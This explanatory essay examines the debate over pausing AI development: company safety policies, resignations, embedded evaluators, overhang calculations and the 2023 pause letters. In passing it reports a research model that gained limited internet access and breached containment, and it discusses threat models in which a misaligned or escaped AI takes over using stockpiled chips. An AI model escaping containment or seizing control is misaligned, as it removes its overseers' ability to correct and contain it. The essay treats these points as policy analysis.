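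Companies resisted much harder when requests turned into legislation. OpenAI and Meta opposed the California bill on catastrophic risks that Newsom vetoed in 2024, while Anthropic cautiously favoured it after amendments. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose AI rules they considered too strict. OpenAI also sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticised it, including one that had campaigned for California's second, weaker bill. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Elon Musk, who was suing it, was behind the nonprofits.

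Some retaliation did occur, mainly against people who wanted laws. The companies kept employing safety researchers and working with outside ones, which is evidence against the broad retaliation that Alexander feared. But he was imagining that the safety community would declare war on AI research. Most of its members never did, so it is still unknown how companies would treat their safety teams in that case.

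### Promises to stop under certain conditions

Friendly relations did produce one kind of commitment to slow down. Safety researchers, including those at the evaluator METR, encouraged companies to decide in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what they would do if a model had them. This let a company promise to stop later without admitting that it should stop now. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they set themselves.

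| Company | Original policy | What happened later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training if models become more dangerous than its safety measures can handle | Applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025; dropped the promise to pause regardless of competitors in February 2026 |
| OpenAI | December 2023: stop developing a model if its risk is still "critical" after safeguards | In April 2025, said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
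| Google DeepMind | May 2024: possibly hold back deployment or development if safeguards are inadequate | In February 2025, described its security levels as recommendations for the whole industry |

The policies had some effect. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone make a biological weapon, so it released the model with the filters and tighter security that its policy required. But days earlier, the company had narrowed the security requirement to exclude theft by some of its own employees.

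In an April 2025 essay, Amodei called progress in AI inexorable and wrote, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." When Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that the company would not help anyone by stopping training models while competitors went ahead. Alexander had given much the same reason for activists to leave the careful companies alone. If Kaplan and Alexander are both right, activists should not push a careful company to stop, and the company should not stop voluntarily.

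MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) called such policies "grossly inadequate" and noted that early attempts to grade companies' risk management had found every company lacking. It granted that AI is unusually hard to assess, since safety engineers in other industries can often estimate the chance of a disaster from decades of records. MIRI wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, so its harsh judgment is unsurprising. But the changes OpenAI and Anthropic made to their promises to stop support its criticism on that point. Both companies made their restraint depend more on what rivals did, and outsiders could not prevent this because the policies were voluntary.

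### Influence from the inside

OpenAI's nonprofit board had more power than any friendly adviser, because it could dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors who dismissed him had links to effective altruism, though the board did not accuse him of unsafe work. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days.

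The team OpenAI announced in July 2023 lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke it up. Leike, who had defended the company's approach on LessWrong in December 2022, then wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". No outside campaign had forced OpenAI to do this. The episode complicates the argument for opposing a slowdown campaign to protect safety teams, because a company can also lose interest in a team without being provoked.

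Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, left that spring because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly as it approached AGI. He now proposes a deal between the United States and China that would forbid AI research from suddenly speeding itself up, so that superintelligence would arrive around 2040 instead of within a few years. According to 80,000 Hours, the plan would also require the data centres that train the most advanced models to publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques. Companies now decide who sees this information. Under the deal, outside researchers could study a company's methods without needing its goodwill, which would remove one of Alexander's main reasons for protecting the alliance.

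People in the field still disagreed about which approach had done more harm. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), interviewers asked them what mistakes the AI safety movement had made. Common answers included supporting the leading AGI companies, which had encouraged a race, and putting people off with weird or extreme views.

Relations later got worse in public. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* complains about a post in which Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, that AI company leaders would discard him "like used toilet paper" if they could. It also complains that so few people objected. Its writer had noticed the same hostility among safety activists, but mostly in private conversations that others can't check.

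### The companies ask for help

By September 2026, some of the demand for a slowdown came from the companies themselves. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that AI was beginning to speed up its own development. OpenAI had just announced an "automated research intern" and had raised serious unsolved safety questions about AI that helps build more powerful successors. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause because China would not join one, and said that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters".

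Byrnes had expected AI researchers to treat people who wanted a slowdown as enemies, but now AI companies were asking for one. It is hard to tell how much they meant it, and what they did on their own is better evidence than their requests. A company risks very little by asking as long as the government is sure to refuse, and Axios pointed out that the companies' business had kept growing throughout their years of warnings.

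OpenAI paused some of its work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding successful behaviour (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, August). After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the changes the company made. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also write a safety case, an argument from evidence that a system is safe enough. A model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release.

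These pauses show that a leading company can stop without waiting for its rivals. Neither lasted more than two weeks, though, so they are poor evidence that a company would accept a delay long enough to lose its lead. A containment failure triggered the second pause, and it would have worried OpenAI's managers even if no one had been campaigning.

### Resignations and resident examiners

Some insiders no longer believed they could do enough from within. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. That month the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, described a surge of public attention to AI risk in its newsletter *AISN #81*. It also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a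 decade above 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Both men could attract attention partly because they had worked for the companies they criticised, so this kind of pressure depended on years of cooperation.

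On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) compares them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The four organisations can publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

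The companies probably chose METR because they were on friendly terms with its staff, who had been testing models with the developers' cooperation since before the release of GPT-4. But in more than three years, cooperation alone had not given METR this much access. Anthropic announced the arrangement within weeks of a highly publicised resignation and a series of disclosures about misbehaving models, when it had a strong reason to show that outsiders could check its claims. The timing suggests that pressure mattered, though negotiations may have begun well before the announcement.

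A week before Anthropic's announcement, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, had urged safety-minded staff to quit, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026). Shah had suggested the opposite in 2022, that people who wanted to buy time should join the companies' safety and governance teams. A mass departure would put more pressure on the companies than a few resignations, and would deprive them of people they need. It would also leave AGI to the employees who worry least, as a commenter had warned lc. Outside examiners could still report their findings, but fewer people inside the companies would want to act on them.

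## Would a delay store up faster progress for later?

One objection to a delay applies even if everybody stops building AI. Chips and training methods might keep improving during the halt, so companies could make years of progress in a few months once they restarted. People in the debate called this stored-up potential an overhang. Most supporters wanted a delay for safety, but a three-year halt followed by a sudden leap might be more dangerous than three years of steady progress.

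### How an overhang builds up

Companies improve AI models largely by using more computing power for training and by finding algorithms that get more ability out of the same amount of computation. If governments banned training any model more capable than today's best, chipmakers would still sell faster and cheaper chips, and researchers would still find better algorithms. If governments lifted the ban after three years, the first company to train a large model could use all of those improvements at once, and its model might improve on its predecessor more than any earlier model did.

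Chips that get cheaper during a delay create a hardware overhang, and methods that go unused create an algorithmic overhang. A ban on all stronger models would let both build up. Many proposals instead cap the number of operations in a training run, since inspectors can count chips. Companies under such a cap can still train a better model whenever they find a better algorithm, so algorithmic progress would reach new models gradually and mainly the hardware overhang would grow.

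### A worked example

The stored factor is how much more effective a training run would be after the halt than before it, for the same money. It equals 2^(T/h) × 2^(T/a), where T is the length of the halt in years, h is the number of years it takes for a dollar to buy twice as much computing power, and a is the number of years it takes for algorithms to become twice as efficient.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimated that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. Ho and colleagues (2024), many of them from Epoch, estimated that better algorithms had halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every 8 months. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, used the algorithm estimate in a 2026 essay written in a personal capacity. Both rates come from past data, and either may have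 changed since.

| Length of halt | Gain from chips | Gain from algorithms | Stored factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 1 year | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| 3 years | 2.3 | 23 | 52 |
| 5 years | 4 | 181 | 724 |

Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took roughly 70 times as much computing power to train as GPT-3. A three-year halt would therefore store up an increase almost that large, while a six-month pause would store up less than one doubling.

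Even the three-year jump would leave AI behind where it would have been without the halt. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. Together with better algorithms, that made runs about 13 times as effective each year, or about 2,000 times in three years. At that rate, a factor of 52 is only about a year and a half of progress. In this example, a three-year halt delays AGI by about a year and a half, because the jump when the halt ends makes up the rest.

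### Chips, money and research during a halt

The difference between 52 and 2,000 comes mostly from increased spending. Computing power per dollar grew by only about 30% a year, so companies reached fourfold or fivefold growth mainly by spending more, and partly through longer training runs and better use of their chips. The effect of a halt therefore depends heavily on what happens to their budgets.

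| What happens during a three-year halt | Stored factor |
| --- | --- |
| Chips and algorithms improve at their usual speeds | 52 |
| Both improve at half their usual speeds | 7 |
| Chips improve as usual, but algorithms don't improve | 2.3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency doubles every 14 months, the slow end of the estimate | 14 |
| Algorithmic efficiency doubles every 5 months, the fast end | 340 |
| Usual speeds, and budgets afterwards jump to where they would have been | 2,000 |

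The LessWrong post *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that a pause would slow nearly everything at once. Companies would spend less on chip research, factories and supporting infrastructure, and fewer people would enter the field. The post cites a recent shortage of AI chips as strong evidence that several bottlenecks would remain after the pause.

A commenter under *Against “argument from overhang risk”* drew the opposite conclusion from the shortage, arguing that if companies are already short of chips, a better supply after the pause should let them leap ahead. The commenter imagined Nvidia releasing three generations of graphics card in three years, each four times as good as the last, so that a dollar would buy 64 times as much computing power, far above the 2.3 in the table. But Nvidia has recently taken about two years per generation, and the fourfold figure came from one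 comparison of how fast two cards run finished models.

Others pointed out that chips have uses besides training new models. Nvidia built its business on video games, and companies need chips to run the models they already have. One commenter thought that a pause limited to the largest training runs would leave about 90% of the overhang problem, because other research would continue and newer companies would have time to catch up with the leaders. Far more people use AI now than at the time of this exchange, so chipmakers would keep more of their customers during a pause on training. A thorough halt to research would store up much less progress for later, but would be harder to enforce.

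Companies also had an overhang of money before anyone proposed a pause. In April 2023, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts put the computing cost of a final training run for a large language model at about $40 million, while the biggest technology companies were worth around $1 trillion. They could have spent much more on training if they had known how to use the money. He expected training budgets to grow dramatically and this gap to shrink, and both happened.

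### Easier takeovers and weaker builders

Rohin Shah listed overhangs first among his major reasons for scepticism about slowing AI. He worried mainly that a misaligned system could take over more easily if it appeared later. With more chips and better algorithms available, it could run more copies of itself or improve itself faster than the same system could have a few years earlier.

A reader of AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), a longer analysis by Stein-Perlman, guessed that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 chips to train but only about 8 to run. On those figures, the computers that trained it could run more than a thousand copies. The gap widens as models grow, since a model three times as large takes roughly nine times as much computing to train but only three times as much to run.

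Shah's version of the argument applies even under a permanent cap on training, because chips would keep piling up and an AI system that escaped or came from a secret project could use them. But delay also gives people time to improve alignment and strengthen their defences, so the argument counts against a delay only if a takeover becomes easier more quickly than those precautions improve.

Yudkowsky's warning that others would soon catch up with the leaders depends on the same trends, which would let weaker and weaker groups build AGI. In the example, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $27 million after one year, $1.9 million after three and $140,000 after five.

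Carlsmith made a similar calculation for algorithmic progress alone. If the leader stops, a rogue group with a tenth of its computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith expected algorithmic progress to slow during a pause, especially if researchers had less computing power for experiments, but thought AI systems that do research might speed that progress up.

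One response is a cap that falls over time, as Borlaug proposed on LessWrong. At the 8-month rate, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10²⁴ after three years to prevent the same capability. Inspectors could easily find a project at the original limit, which would use about 8,000 chip-years on Nvidia's H100, but might miss one using about 350. Carlsmith thought a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending systems this way for at least a few years, and perhaps decently longer. But ensuring that nobody anywhere did secret research would require a surveillance system that Carlsmith found "extremely scary in itself".

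Cheaper training limits how long a delay can last, because weaker groups eventually become able to build dangerous systems too. This doesn't make the delay harmful, since those groups would gain the same ability if the leaders kept going. The leaders would just have built the dangerous systems first, which is no benefit to someone who expects that to be fatal.

### Is it safer to go fast now?

In the "Safety from speed" section of her essay, Grace listed related reasons for welcoming fast progress in the short term. If people build each system as soon as they can, progress should be smoother. That makes it harder for one group to get far ahead, and people are less likely to trust a system that turns out to be much more powerful than they expected. Safety research may also work better on more advanced systems. If progress can only be slowed by a limited amount, for instance because the leading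 builder has a limited lead, it might be better to save the slowdown for later. Finally, if progress follows some underlying limit, such as a steadily growing hardware budget, pushing ahead now would force slower progress later and give people more time with informative systems that were not yet catastrophic.

Grace found all of this plausible, but also "plausibly wrong". She knew of no decisive analysis and didn't attempt one.

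The commenter under her essay who wanted to prepare for a slowdown after a clear warning also thought extra time would be worth more after such a warning. They guessed that a year with quite advanced AI might be worth ten times as much to safety researchers as a year with 2022 models, since researchers could test their ideas on the kinds of system that mattered. The commenter considered the reply that research takes many steps in sequence, which would make early years valuable too, but thought that replacing bad theories had usually required a lot of new evidence as well as time.

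The worked example gives a rough test of this advice. A three-year halt gives researchers three more years with today's models, but the jump afterwards takes away about a year and a half that they would have spent with somewhat better ones. If those better models would have made research twice as productive, the gain and the loss roughly cancel out. In a 2023 discussion of whether safety researchers had sped up AI, a commenter similarly calculated that losing a year now and getting half a year back later breaks even if later years are twice as good. The commenter thought that accelerating progress had probably gone from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3.

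The effect of a jump in progress after a pause also depends on when the pause happens. If dangerous systems are still a long way off, the jump skips only fairly harmless models, and the last stage before dangerous ones takes as long as it would have anyway. A pause just before systems become dangerous gives researchers more valuable time, but if it ends suddenly, a company could go well past that point in a single training run. A late pause therefore needs a gradual ending much more than an early one.

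The idea of saving delay for later also assumes that delaying now makes it harder to delay in the future. A writer who had suggested this on the EA Forum later said it was only a possibility, since delaying now might instead make it easier to delay again. The writer still expected progress to be less gradual after a moratorium, even if governments lifted it slowly.

If advanced AI would be very beneficial, waiting also does harm by delaying those benefits. Carlsmith discussed a 2026 paper in which Nick Bostrom considered only the interests of people now alive, who might live much longer with the help of safe superintelligence. Bostrom concluded that a pause of more than a few years would usually be bad for them, even if the initial risk was very high. The result depended on how fast the risk fell during the pause.

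Carlsmith gave more weight to future generations and favoured delay more. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith put the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers, another year's delay would be worthwhile as long as it reduced the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thought this would be quite easy for a few years, though perhaps not for decades. That is more lenient than the commenter's advice to wait, but it assumes an ideal pause that starts and stops at the right time.

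### OpenAI and Conjecture

OpenAI used the overhang argument to explain why it was building AGI quickly. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (February 2023), Sam Altman wrote that many people at the company thought it safest for AGI to come soon and then improve slowly. They expected that an early arrival would leave less of a "compute overhang", and hoped a gradual transition would give them time to learn from experience how to solve safety problems.

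One LessWrong user called this logic "obviously self-serving" but also thought it fairly solid. The user reasoned that people who stepped aside would leave the unused computing power to somebody nearly as competent, who would then advance more quickly. The user added that regulation was different because it could slow everyone.

A critic in the same discussion thought OpenAI was making the problem worse, because its success encouraged chipmakers to design products for large models, and others learned from it how to build data centres, prepare data and train at scale. The lack of such hardware and knowledge had been an obstacle to a sudden jump. The critic would have taken the argument more seriously if OpenAI had put comparable effort into alignment or had published fewer hints for its competitors.

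Altman's later plans also fitted poorly with a fear of too much computing power. In early 2024, according to press reports, he was trying to raise trillions of dollars to expand the world's supply of chips. Chips that companies use immediately don't create an overhang, but a larger industry would produce more chips during any later pause. In May 2023, OpenAI had suggested a different remedy, which was that leading developers could agree to limit how much the most advanced AI improved each year. An enforceable limit would deal with the overhang directly, without anyone having to rush.

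Conjecture, a London company founded to work on alignment, had already argued against the general argument in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply to Shah and Paul Christiano. Christiano had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for the kinds of answer that people prefer. He argued that avoiding this method would make people underestimate AI for longer, and that progress would then be more abrupt when they found out what models could do.

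Conjecture answered that there was no clear difference between removing an overhang and discovering new capabilities. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. For a few years, hardly anyone knew the technique outside a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. Once it became widely known, companies began training models to reason this way, and the models' abilities improved significantly. Conjecture believed that the earlier ignorance had slowed progress drastically. A commenter asked why it believed this.

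The example is good evidence that a hidden ability can be important, since companies later built their strongest models around step-by-step reasoning. It is harder to know how long progress was delayed because the ability was unknown. Conjecture was right that using up an overhang brings the next advance closer, so anyone who recommends doing so has to show that smoother progress is worth the lost time. But Conjecture did not show that having more time, followed by a larger jump, would be safer.

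### Belrose's case against a pause

Nora Belrose, who led interpretability research at EleutherAI, made a much fuller case in September 2023, in an EA Forum debate about pausing AI. She argued that a pause would worsen alignment research, make a sudden leap in AI more likely, and push development underground or into countries with looser rules.

She argued that alignment research depends on feedback, because engineers rarely get a complex system right on the first try and need to watch what it does, correct it and try again. A pause in 2023 would have restricted alignment researchers to models no more powerful than GPT-4, which she thought they could already align pretty well. She compared this with the years before GPT-3, when researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and spent much of their time on theory. MIRI, a leader in that work, had since said that its efforts had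 failed.

Belrose thought nearly all the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI came from sudden leaps in capability. When each system is only modestly more capable than the last, people can use well-tested systems to help align the new one. After a leap, the new system might be too clever for its makers and their older systems to correct.

Belrose expected a pause to cause such a leap because most proposals did not restrict chip research. If computing power per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, it would be 16 times as high after ten years and 256 times as high after twenty. Existing models would also become more useful, since cheaper chips let a model try many ideas, compare them and check its own work. Governments could lift the pause gradually, but she doubted that they would manage it, because the pressure to end it quickly would grow as countries outside the agreement caught up.

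David Manheim, another participant in the debate, called this a straw man because nobody was proposing to stop temporarily and then remove every limit, though he agreed that doing so would make a sudden leap more likely. He wanted a halt to lead into lasting international rules. Belrose replied that he was unlikely to get enough countries to agree, so the result would be either a pause with too few members or no pause. She also opposed a successful global pause, because she feared that a government strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny.

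Manheim's reply answers the claim that a pause must end in a sudden jump in capabilities, but Belrose had a fair point that advocates don't control how their policy ends. Her comparison with the years before GPT-3 is weaker, because few people worked on alignment then and a pause today would leave researchers with systems far more capable than GPT-4. The case for letting companies continue so that alignment researchers have realistic systems to study was therefore stronger in 2023 than it is now.

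### How a cap would end

Stein-Perlman thought people often overstated the overhang argument. An overhang causes rapid progress only if a restriction ends suddenly or fails, and companies can then catch up to where they would have been without it. The argument doesn't apply to some ways of slowing AI, such as making computing power more expensive or spreading ideas less widely.

He compared two simple models. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, so a company that has stopped catches up when it resumes. In the other, the company continues from where it stopped, at its old speed. He thought reality was between the two. To estimate where, he suggested asking how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if somebody had trained a model of its size in 2018, or what a company would get if it tried a training run of 10²⁸ operations immediately.

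Full catch-up seemed unrealistic to him because companies learn from experience. A training run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the company had completed one a tenth as large a year earlier. AI progress also leads to further progress, since better models bring in revenue, investment, talented staff and useful data, and a pause interrupts all of these.

The two models have opposite implications for a company that pauses alone. If it can easily catch up, it keeps most of its lead but creates a large overhang. If it can't, it loses the whole period of the pause but has little stored progress to release. An opponent of a voluntary pause therefore can't fully press both the objection that the company would permanently fall behind and the objection that it would leap forward when it resumed.

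A cap could end suddenly because it reached a fixed expiry date, a court struck it down, or a government panicked about a foreign rival. Stein-Perlman advised people who design caps to plan for what comes after them, preferably a ceiling that rises gradually or a system of safety audits for each large training run.

Carlsmith likewise rejected the picture of one long pause followed by an unrestricted race. A sensible system would apply again at each new level of capability and let developers continue once they met its safety standards. This would be fairly straightforward inside one country, where a government agency could review a company's evidence without showing it to competitors. It would be much harder between rivals like the United States and China. Inspectors might need to see valuable secrets to judge whether an American model was safe, and American officials would expect Chinese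 inspectors to pass them on. Ending a pause gradually would best prevent an overhang, but it therefore requires more trust than a simple halt, and each leak would help secret projects advance.

### Did other technologies leap after a pause?

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger (2023) looked for historical cases in which steady progress paused for an outside reason, then grew rapidly back to the old trend as people used inputs that had improved in the meantime. He searched a database of 135 technologies and AI Impacts' 21 case studies of technological progress, examined several hundred graphs, and concluded that there were no good examples.

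The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not resume in earnest until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, and these became easier for private buyers to get after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record. Record speeds then rose very quickly for two years, but never quite returned to the old trend before progress stopped again. Hardly anyone was spending much money on fast cars, so this is weak evidence about an industry as well funded as AI.

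The capacity of optical cables followed the expected curve better, but the pause came from the technology itself, because engineers had to make three changes at once before the next generation would work. Heninger also considered Prohibition, when the United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while industry elsewhere improved. He couldn't find suitable prices, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

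Heninger suggested several reasons for the lack of examples. Temporary bans often last, because the coalition that won them still exists and the banned industry has less money to fight back. Governments also tend to replace a ban with stricter rules than existed before it, and scientists did the same after their moratorium on recombinant DNA. Investors and talented people leave a field that looks blocked, and the people are slow to return. Finally, a pause reduces demand for the input that is supposed to keep improving in the meantime. This effect would have been tiny for jet engines, since fast cars made up almost none of their market, but AI companies are among the chip industry's biggest customers.

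Readers of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* discussed the navies of the 1920s and 1930s as another possible case of overhang, since treaties had limited warship construction. One person replied that the American navy might have shown something similar, but the navies of the other great powers had not. A rising trend in navies also mostly meant that a country was spending a larger share of its income on warships.

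A reader raised a more serious objection on the AI Impacts blog, arguing that research on a technology usually limits its progress, so pausing that research stores up no progress for later. AI could behave differently if computing power is what limits it and keeps getting cheaper. Another commenter noted that long pauses with an outside cause are very rare, so the historical record offers few chances to observe an overhang. Heninger's search is therefore better evidence that a leap is not the default than that one is impossible. He reached roughly the same conclusion, and expected AI progress to resume at a similar or slower speed after a ban, if governments lifted the ban at all.

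### Do better algorithms need more computers?

Algorithms account for most of the stored factor in the worked example, so the result depends on whether researchers can keep improving them while training larger models is banned. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach, Neil Thompson and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Using small experiments and a survey of other research, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Much of the rest came from the switch to transformers, the design behind modern language models. The advantage of transformers over older networks grows as they use more computing power.

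This weakens the argument about rogue groups, because a group with little computing power gets much less from new algorithms than the 8-month figure implies. But if someone discovers a method during a pause that works best at very large scale, companies can't benefit fully until the pause ends and they are free to train large models, and then they may get much of the gain at once.

Researchers may also need large experiments to find such methods. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data from four leading AI companies to estimate whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. One version of their model suggested that they can, but another, which accounted for how large frontier experiments have become, suggested that they can't. If the second version is right, a cap on training would slow algorithmic progress as well, and the stored factor would be closer to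 7 than to 52.

### When AI systems do the research

In 2022, people mostly pictured human researchers improving algorithms during a pause. Today's models could do much of that work. METR tracks their progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

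These results count against one of the arguments for speed. If fast progress used up an overhang and slowed later progress, the doubling time should have lengthened as companies spent more on training. METR estimated it at about seven months in March 2025, and it has since roughly halved, though the tasks have also changed. Rapid progress may still have been smoother than a pause followed by a leap, but it hasn't yet led to a slower period.

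They also make a ban that covers only training less effective. Companies could use existing models to search for better algorithms and run more copies as chips got cheaper. If this doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, efficiency would double every four months, and a three-year halt would store up a factor of nearly 1,200 instead of 52. By Carlsmith's reasoning, a group with a tenth of the leader's computing power could then catch up in a little over a year.

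Time horizons can't show whether the speed would double. The 27-hour figure is based on checkable tasks, which leave out some of the judgement research requires, such as choosing a promising question. Models would also still need computing power to test ideas. But METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so a government planning a pause could not safely assume algorithmic progress would stay at its old rate.

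A pause could restrict the use of AI for capabilities research as well as the size of training runs, but this would be difficult to check because the same models and chips could also be used for alignment research. Carlsmith thought having AI do alignment research was the best use of the extra time, since human alignment researchers are few and slow. Banning AI systems from all AI research would reduce the overhang but give up much of the safety work that the pause was meant to allow. If AI were allowed to do only alignment research, inspectors would have to distinguish that work from capabilities research, which is often hard even for the people doing it.

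## From the forum to the 2023 letters and pause campaigns

Between late March and the end of May 2023, three public statements brought the idea of restraining AI to people who had never heard of LessWrong. All three came from people with close ties to the AI safety community, but they called for very different things.

| Statement | Made public | Request | Who signed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open letter from the Future of Life Institute | 29 March | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and thousands of others |
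| Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in TIME | 29 March | An indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs | Yudkowsky alone |
| Statement from the Center for AI Safety | 30 May | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others |

### What each statement asked for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn helped to found in 2014. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. The letter said that the pause had to be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose one if companies could not arrange it quickly. During the pause, companies and outside experts would write shared safety rules,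 and independent auditors would check that they were followed. Two days later, FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) said that other AI research and existing products could continue.

The letter is dated 22 March but became public a week later. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatures on 29 March, and the total has since reached 31,810. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

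Yudkowsky didn't sign either. In TIME he called the proposed pause better than nothing and said he respected the signers, but he thought they understated the danger and asked for too little. He guessed that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years. He wanted governments to shut down the large computer clusters that train AI, track every graphics chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. Armies would get no exemption, and countries in the agreement should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

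Many readers thought Yudkowsky was proposing nuclear strikes. He explained on 31 March that he meant conventional weapons, and that countries should be prepared to use them even if the data centre's owner threatened nuclear retaliation.

The third statement was a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not ask anyone to slow down AI development. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis among the signatories. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but nobody signed for Meta. According to the preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers kept the statement short because people found it hard to voice concern about the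 worst risks.

### What carried over from 2022

Like Grace, FLI answered the belief that technology follows a fixed path by naming things people have held back. A footnote to the letter lists human cloning, changes to genes that children inherit, gain-of-function research and eugenics, the first two of which Grace had also used. Gain-of-function research is an odd choice, because pessimists on LessWrong had spent a year citing it as something governments would not ban, and the United States was still funding it in March 2023. FLI also asked researchers to concentrate on making existing systems safer and easier to interpret. Grace had counted this change of direction as a way of slowing dangerous AI.

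Yudkowsky's article has even more in common with the forum debate. He wanted diplomats to make clear that anyone who talked of an arms race was "a fool", since everybody would live or die together. This is the suicide race from Grace's essay, though he was much surer than she was that it described the real world. He also wrote that friends had told him that people outside the industry, when they first heard about the danger, said maybe nobody should build AGI. This gave him "a tiny flash of hope". Andrew Critch and Grace had reported similar reactions from drivers and shop assistants.

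lc's post had compared the AI safety community's position to Israel's efforts to delay an Iranian bomb, while ruling out sabotage. Yudkowsky also used an Israeli example when critics told him that treaties bind only the countries that sign them. He cited Israel's 1981 air strike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. He thought Iraq might otherwise have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Historians disagree about this, and some think the strike pushed Iraq into a larger secret programme. If so, the strike would be a poor model for stopping hidden AI projects.

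Neither March statement repeated the worry about friends in AI companies. Grace had quoted Yudkowsky in 2022 on the danger that spreading fear would alienate the leading companies, and a few months later he was calling for governments to close those companies' data centres. He was still pessimistic, and said in a later addendum that he didn't expect anyone to adopt his plan and that he had spent twenty years trying to create better options.

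FLI's letter barely hints at the argument that had motivated the forum debate, and it never uses the word "extinction". It asks whether machines should flood the media with propaganda, automate fulfilling jobs, or eventually outnumber and replace people, and whether anyone should risk losing control of civilisation. It also argues that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions, a democratic argument that had been marginal on LessWrong. In February 2023, OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for leading developers to agree to limit their growth. The letter quotes this statement and replies, "That point is now."

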